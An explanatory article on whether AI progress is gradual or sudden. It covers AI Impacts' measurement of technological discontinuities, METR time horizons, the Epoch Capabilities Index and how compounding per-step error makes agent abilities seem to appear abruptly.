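# Gradual and sudden progress in AI, and how to judge whether a shift could have been foreseen

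## What gradual and sudden progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves gradually by most measures, but some of its effects on the world arrive within weeks. Researchers and forecasters use "gradual" and "sudden" to mean several different things, and they disagree about how well anyone can foresee a sudden change.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI programs rather than people, shows how the same event can seem unprecedented to some observers and unsurprising to others. It opened in late January 2026, and within days Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of AI agents were using it. Jack Clark wrote in *Into the mist* (2026) that most earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026) that the posts' science-fiction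 tone did not surprise him, because the programs had learned from Reddit threads and stories about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander thought it unsurprising that such a site would quickly turn strange, but was surprised anyway. These views are compatible, because Clark was describing the number of agents and Mollick the content of their posts.

### The basic terms

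A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can write a plausible continuation of any text a person gives it. In a chat tool such as ChatGPT, the user types a message, a language model answers, and nothing more happens until the user types again.

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or messages. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by this loop, in which the model plans, tries something and adapts to the outcome. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes, runs and corrects software.

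In a networked agent society, many AI agents read and reply to one another through a shared, lasting channel. On Moltbook, the channel was a public forum. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that, according to Alexander, began as one user's modification of Claude Code.

### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

The strictest definition of sudden progress is based on measurement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a study of whether human-level AI might arrive in a jump, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress at the old rate that would have produced the same gain. In the paper's example, a jump in computer chess in 2007 was worth a bit over five years, though it only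 made programs better at chess.

People also say "discontinuous" when they mean that a new kind of event has become possible. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes sites full of autonomous agents in this sense, as "a qualitatively new class of online environment". Clark made the same point with an old saying, that quantity has a quality all its own. AI Impacts deliberately excludes such cases. When a factory makes its first scooter of a given model, for example, the count of that model goes from zero to one, which on their measure is infinitely many years of progress in one step. The example also shows that novelty depends on how finely we categorize things, since the model is new but scooters already existed.

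A shift can also be a surprise, meaning that people had given it a low probability, so the same shift can surprise one observer but not another. Later testimony is a poor guide to how surprised people were, because those who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was, which is known as hindsight bias. It is simplest to use "discontinuity" only for the measured jump and to call the other two "a new kind of event" and "a surprise".

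An invented example of repeated doubling shows how the three differ. The longest job a program can finish unaided lasts 1 minute in year 0 and doubles every year, reaching 1,024 minutes in year 10. An office will hand work to the program only if it can work unaided for a full eight-hour day, or 480 minutes. One forecaster expects the figure to double each year, while another expects it to rise each year by as many minutes as it did the year before.

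| Year | Longest job (minutes) | Forecast by doubling | Forecast by adding last year's gain | Can it finish a full day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 96 | No |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 192 | No |
| 9 | 512 | 512 | 384 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 768 | Yes |

The series has no discontinuity relative to its doubling trend, because year 9 brings exactly one year of progress, like every other year. But between year 8 and year 9 the office goes from handing over nothing to handing over entire days of work, which is a new kind of event. Whether the change surprises forecasters depends on their method. A forecaster who doubles last year's figure expects 512 minutes and foresees the change, while one who adds last year's gain expects 384, well short of the 480 needed to hand over a full day's work.

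The last doubling also adds 512 minutes, one more than all the earlier doublings combined, so on ordinary graph paper the line seems to rise steeply at the end. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same line is straight. If the office had recorded full days handed over instead of minutes, it would have nine zeros followed by a large number. "Smooth" and "sudden" therefore describe a particular quantity in a history, not the history as a whole.

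### The accumulation argument

The office is a small instance of a more general argument about how gradual improvement can have sudden results:

1. **Small steps.** Each improvement in AI systems is small, and keeps close to the trend that earlier improvements set.
2. **Thresholds.** Some outcomes depend on a critical level, so that a small change in an input which crosses that level causes a large change in the outcome.
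3. **Clustering.** AI systems can cross several such levels within a short time.
4. **Conclusion.** Small steps can therefore yield a new kind of event, without any discontinuity in the abilities underneath.

One threshold would be enough to support the conclusion in its weakest form. Clustering of thresholds matters when an event needs several conditions at once. A large network of agents, for example, needs models that can work unattended, a scaffold that ordinary people can install, and running costs low enough that owners leave their agents on. The event can't happen until the last condition is met. If the conditions are met over ten years, partial versions appear in the meantime and people get used to them, but if they are all met within a few months, the full version appears before many people have noticed a partial one.

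The small-steps premise would fail if a single advance moved a long-running measure many years ahead of its trend. That jump, rather than an accumulation of small steps, would then explain the new event. A combined score can rise steadily even when one ability it covers improves suddenly, so anyone hoping to refute the premise should look at individual tests too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, is one such score, and gives each model a single number drawn from more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark (2026) writes that the index's graph looks like a bunch of lines going up, and that it gives him vertigo because he knows something of what lies beneath.

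Much of the history of technology is evidence against thresholds. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual reason: if engineers can do something well in a year, they can usually do it slightly less well in nine-tenths of a year, because most technologies combine many small inventions and work tolerably without some of them. Guns, for example, were worse than crossbows at first and improved gradually. The claim that a given outcome depends on a threshold is therefore wrong if weaker versions of the technology existed earlier and had proportionately weaker effects.

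AI Impacts makes the related objection that a new technology that really mattered would also cause a jump in some broader measure people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, so important things seldom start from nothing. This objection applies to the invented office. In year 8 the program could already do more than half a day's work, and a sensible manager would have paid for that. Only the office's all-or-nothing rule creates the threshold. AI Impacts does allow that researchers may have failed to look properly at very broad measures when unusual technologies appeared. Still, anyone who claims a threshold needs to show that the halfway version was worth little.

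The clustering hypothesis would be wrong if the critical levels turned out to be years apart, with a useful product at each stage. The best historical example for it is the nuclear weapon, which, according to the LessWrong essay, could not work at all until many breakthroughs came together. Without a way to simulate the implosion, the Manhattan Project's enriched uranium would have been mostly useless. The essay classes the result as discontinuous progress, so clustered thresholds can also produce a true discontinuity in the final output, even when the parts advanced one at a time.

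The main reason to expect clustering in AI is that many products share the same few models, so one better model can raise many abilities together. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do very well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. This unevenness is evidence against clustering, because the abilities may reach their critical levels at different times.

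Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that such events can happen. It does not establish where the critical levels are, so it cannot be used to predict when the events will happen.

### One smooth curve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the gradual view in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "Singularity" is a term for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and technology becomes impossible to predict. Altman wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

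This correctly describes exponential growth. Someone at 32 in the doubling series looks back on values between 1 and 16 and ahead to values as high as 1,024. Someone at 512 sees the same pattern on a larger scale, because five doublings ahead is always 32 times the present level and five doublings back is always one thirty-second of it. Altman adds that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the bare minimum). For example, people stop being amazed that AI can write a good paragraph and start asking for a novel.

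The sentence is weaker as evidence about AI, because the essay contains no measurements of the curve and Altman sells the technology. A smooth curve also doesn't rule out new kinds of events. Altman lists several, including agents that do "real cognitive work", which he places in 2025, and robots that can do tasks in the physical world, which he says may arrive in 2027. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year after the essay he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". An exponential curve looks the same from every point, so anyone who announces that the singularity has arrived must also have some threshold in mind.

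The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained instead that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when the default is for things not to be fine. Whether progress is smooth has no bearing on that dispute, because smooth progress can also lead to a bad outcome.

### Why the difference matters

In practice the distinctions decide how much warning people get and whether past trends can guide them. For a quantity that doubles steadily, the warning time before a known threshold is

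warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level).

In year 8 of the office example, the ratio is 480 ÷ 256, or 1.875. Growing by that ratio takes about 0.91 of a doubling, so the office has roughly 11 months. If the program's range doubled every four months instead, the office would have less than four months, though the curve would be just as smooth. For this reason, the LessWrong essay distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is "continuous, but fast", which people often confuse.

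The formula also requires the threshold, which is usually harder to determine. A forecaster who knows only that it lies between 240 and 960 minutes can narrow the date only to a two-year window, even if the trend holds perfectly.

A discontinuity does more damage than a mere surprise, which people could have foreseen by asking the right question of the past record. In a discontinuity, extrapolating the trend gives the wrong answer, and there may be no warning. AI Impacts says a large enough jump could give one party a decisive advantage. Its researchers think jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare in technology generally. They were unconvinced by the arguments that AI would be an exception, though they called the question open.

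Governments face the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, so officials have no single trend to plan by. Waiting for a measured jump would not resolve the dilemma either, because an official tracking the minutes in the office example would reach year 10 without seeing one.

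## How the size of a jump is measured

The research group AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, so that it can compare jumps in technologies as different as ships and explosives. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), the group tried to find out how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends, so that anyone wondering whether AI will do the same could start from a historical rate.

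### The method

The researchers took a candidate, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose a metric that it should have improved, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They collected the metric's past records and estimated how fast it had been improving before each new one. For a metric that rises by about the same amount every year, the size of a jump is

jump in years = (new record − previous record) ÷ old gain per year − years since the previous record.

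In AI Impacts' example, a metric has been rising by two units a year, and the previous record, set five years ago, is 600 units. A new development reaches 800, a gain equal to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

For a metric that grows by a steady percentage, the ratio of the two records replaces the difference between them:

jump in years = ln(new record ÷ previous record) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate) − years since the previous record.

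Subtracting the elapsed years keeps overdue progress from counting as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend in a day, the formula gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

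The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a metric doubles from 100 to 200. If it had been growing by 10 units a year, the jump equals 100 ÷ 10, or 10 years of progress, which just reaches the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. If it had been growing by 10% a year, the jump equals ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years, and falls short. A longer record is needed to distinguish the two trends, because they look nearly the same in the year before the jump, when the metric rose to 100 from 90 in the first case and from about 91 in the second.

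The same problem arises with real records. In his own investigation, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at the record time for travelling around the world. The first record by plane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if earlier records had been falling by a steady number of days a year, but 40.5 years ahead if they had been falling by a steady percentage. Yuri Gagarin's flight into orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first calculation and 27.5 by the second. Sempere points out that the first model eventually predicts negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer the second.

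AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out rules for these choices. In doubtful cases the researchers lean towards assuming steady percentage growth, and they don't search for better-fitting curves. If progress seems to have sped up permanently, they wait for two surprising points in a row and start a new trend at the third. These rules make the cases comparable but don't guarantee that the chosen curve is right.

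The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). If ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was roughly 400 years ahead of its time. But warships of the period had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve allowed ships of any size soon afterwards.

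Sempere got a third answer, about 40 years, by counting how long it took for another ship to exceed the *Great Eastern*'s length, which happened in 1899. This method needs no fitted curve, so it avoids the argument about which shape to use. But nobody could have known the answer until 41 years after the ship was built. The answer also depends on whether anyone wanted a bigger ship, and rivals had little reason to hurry because the *Great Eastern* lost money for years.

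### What AI Impacts found

Grace reported on 37 technological trends, though the project's main page counts 38. Ten events clearly put a metric more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, and another five clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 events departed from the researchers' best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too short, sparse or noisy for the departure to mean much.

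Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as strong as TNT, pound for pound, to roughly twice as strong. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the researchers found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives, although the evidence was weak.

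The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more useful for thinking about AI, because steady progress seems to have caused the jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing. By the time planes had that range, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first crossing added all of those gains to the transatlantic speed record at once. It was about four times as fast as the best liner, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload across the ocean.

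Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. An unpowered missile must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, and rockets were already improving faster than planes. Anyone following both trends could have seen that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket could fly that far.

These cases are weak evidence of how common jumps are, because AI Impacts favoured trends that seemed likely to contain one. It chose from about ninety suggestions, some gathered through a public bounty. It found at least one large and robust jump in 32% of the trends, which it treats as only a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The two AI metrics in the collection, error rates in image recognition and the ratings of chess programs, contained no jump of ten years.

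Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because AI Impacts kept finding them where nobody had expected any. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend. This weakens AI Impacts' earlier view that jumps of more than ten years are rare, although Grace still calls them "not that common".

### How common jumps are

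To avoid the selection problem, Sempere took 50 technologies for *A prior for technological discontinuities* from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. He read a little about each technology and judged whether it had ever made a jump. By his count, 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", including those in aviation, radar and transistors, so the rate of big jumps was 24% of the 50 technologies.

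Sempere guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of the twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. He also calculated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, so a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives about a 0.1% chance of a big jump each year for a technology one knows nothing else about. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, but admitted that he had no principled way to make these adjustments.

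One commenter on the post objected that Sempere's list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it will probably have had a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare. Counting fields would then overstate the chance of a jump in any single technology. Sempere then sorted his entries into broad and narrow. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24%, but medium ones were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%. With only 50 entries, the equal rate of big jumps is weak evidence against the objection. Sempere also suspected that his own interest in discontinuities had led him to see too many of them.

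Another commenter thought the distinction between gradual and sudden progress was close to useless, because almost anything looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe, but they would have seemed sudden to the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using measured continuity to reassure people. Continuity is still worth measuring, because a forecaster needs to know about both the European trend and the Aztecs' surprise.

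The commenters also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, about ten times as many as the largest model before it. Sempere suggested it might be a discontinuity. One commenter replied that GPT-3 had followed a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources its developers put in, so any jump would have been in spending. Another pointed out that a model can stay on trend in predicting text and still improve suddenly at something of more practical importance, such as writing code. They agreed that GPT-3 probably hadn't done so.

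### METR's time horizon

AI researchers now have several years of data on a few broad metrics, so they can apply the same arithmetic to language models. The best-known metric is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

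METR gets this number in three steps. It pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then sets an AI agent to work on the same tasks, several times each. Finally it fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. One way of writing such a curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

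METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

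METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table below uses four of its figures to show each model's lead over the previous one, calculated with AI Impacts' formula. The old rate is METR's estimate for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Progress since the model above, at the old rate (days) | Days elapsed | Days ahead |
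|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 198 | 51 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 161 | 113 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 114 | 109 | 5 |

None of these models is even half a year ahead. The largest lead, o3's, may be noise, because METR's intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) overlap. METR later corrected an error in these measurements, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

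The table also shows that the ten-year bar is almost useless for a trend this fast. Ten years at the old rate is 18.6 doublings, so a jump of that size would multiply the record by about 400,000. Starting from Opus 4.5, the next model would have to complete tasks that take a person about a thousand years of full-time work. A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation for computing power, finding that a secret project with 10,000 times the budget of the known ones would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend. The lack of a ten-year discontinuity in AI is therefore no reason for comfort, since being even one year ahead would be a big event in a field that moves this fast.

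### Jumps in level and changes of slope

The models in the table are all early relative to the old trend, as one would expect if the trend had become steeper. After a one-time jump in level, the metric grows at its old rate, so its lead over the old trend stays the same. If the slope increases instead, there is no sudden jump, but the lead keeps growing.

Suppose a metric has been rising by 8 points a year. If it jumps by an extra 8 points and then continues as before, it will stay one year ahead of the old trend. If instead its rate doubles to 16 points a year, it will be one year ahead after one year, two years ahead after two, and so on. At the end of the first year, the reading is the same in both cases. A forecaster would need readings from during that year or after it to tell which had happened.

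Discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace found such rate changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before it jumped in 1987, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

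The slope of METR's series has become steeper. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as an increase from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold growth a year, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

But part of the change came from METR's choice of tasks. When METR moved to the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better but says they probably measure a slightly different quantity.

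The tasks also limit what the series can show. METR designs them to be self-contained, with answers a program can check, and has found that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A time horizon can therefore be accurate for METR's tasks but a poor guide to what AI can do in an office or a laboratory.

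### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so progress makes sense in points a year but not in percentages.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate has roughly held.

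Like METR's results, this is a change of slope, so the size of any later jump depends on the trend it is measured against. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher. At 8 points a year, that gain would take a little over two years, which puts Astra about a year ahead of the trend, but at 15 points a year Astra was on time.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that such comparisons mean anything. Calling one model a bigger leap than another requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer, and Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for instance, the step from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would matter far more than any later improvement. Lewis thinks a benchmark can at best show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

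Measuring in years helps only a little. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the formula's answer, but replacing the scores with their logarithms does. That is why the invented jump from 100 to 200 was worth 10 years on one assumption and 7.3 on the other. Sempere's way of sizing the *Great Eastern*, by waiting for a longer ship, avoids this problem because it requires knowing only which ships were longer than others. But a forecaster can't use it to judge today whether a new model is a jump, because its rivals haven't caught up yet.

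### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, is a good test of these methods because observers disagreed about whether it broke the trend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI progress, judged it near the trend on the ECI. On the cyber tasks of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, it was above the trend. Both findings could be right, because a jump in one ability can have little effect on an index built from many benchmarks.

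METR's evidence is harder to use. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the model to its chart with an estimate of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice at the same time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had too few hard tasks. Its January set included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the set nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half is beyond the range the set covers, so METR can only guess at it by extending the curve.

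The lower limit of sixteen hours still allows a rough calculation. It is three times the January figure for Opus 4.5, or about 1.6 doublings. That much progress would take ten months on the old trend of one doubling every 196 days, but less than five months on the newer trend of one every 89 days. METR evaluated Mythos Preview about four months after Opus 4.5 came out, so the model was at least six months early by the old trend and perhaps a few weeks early by the newer one. Claude Opus 4.6 had already covered much of the distance in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

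The older trend would have put the record at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who works at METR. Mythos Preview came close to that, or passed it, by the spring. This is evidence against the older trend, but it doesn't establish a jump, because a steeper trend predicts the same result. A much larger leap can't be ruled out either, because METR's estimate has no reliable upper limit.

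METR has since added longer tasks and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on another outlet's account, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. That would suggest a steep trend rather than a single leap at Mythos Preview. The gains were weaker on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

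Evidence from inside Anthropic also favours a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The models that Anthropic had trained but not released do not fit that reading, because they continue to move further above the old trend. After a single step, they would have stayed a constant distance above it.

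METR had access to those models when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

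Anthropic tests for a break in a similar way, by comparing rates of progress. Its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, gave an estimated ratio of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders, who have only public data on released models, are therefore fitting their trends to an older and slower part of the curve.

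Anthropic's safety policy uses this ratio to set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

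The measurements can't settle a disagreement this small, because the confidence interval includes values both above and below two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate, for well-defined tasks in general, runs from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgments.

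## How steady improvement can produce a sudden new ability

A long task fails if any essential step fails. Small improvements at each step can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes into one that usually does. This explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly while broad measures, such as METR's time horizon and the ECI, rise steadily.

### Multiplying small errors

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and nobody repairs its mistakes. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

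chance of success = pⁿ.

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent finishes half the time:

half-success length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length finished half the time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 98% to 99.9% raises its success rate on a 100-step task from about one in eight to nine in ten. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is a gain of less than two points near the top of the scale, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that progress was running out.

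The error rate is a better guide to the half-success length than the accuracy is. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. An agent needs 95.8% accuracy per step for a half-success length of 16 steps, 97.9% for 32, 98.9% for 64 and 99.5% for 128. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

The rise in success is less abrupt than the table suggests, though. To go from 10% to 90% success on a task of any length, an agent must cut its error rate by a factor of about 22 (ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9), which is roughly four and a half halvings. If the error rate halves every four months, that takes 18 months. On a longer task, the climb starts later but takes just as long. Multiplication alone therefore produces rapid improvement, but not overnight. It feels sudden to someone who tried an agent, gave up and came back a year and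 a half later. It can also feel sudden to a buyer with a minimum standard, because going from 50% to 80% takes only six or seven months at the same pace.

### Testing the formula on real models

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that tests made up of short tasks understate progress. They then tested models on a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers could lengthen the task as much as they liked without making any step harder.

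The experiments covered two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would give that result, but accuracy on the first step was higher, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

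One cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models did well with a long history if it was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong.

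The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could add up more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, those limits would imply accuracies per step of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. GPT-5 would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than Gemini, although its limit was 18 times as high.

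That calculation is only illustrative, because a model can in principle add numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues also say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and may have several good plans.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely come divided into steps that anyone can count. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by borrowing METR's measure of length, human working time, and supposing that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives

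chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ H),

where t and H are, as in METR's curve, the human working time and the 50% time horizon. H is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day job.

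Ord's model predicts how much shorter an agent's horizon becomes when users demand more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours could offer 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

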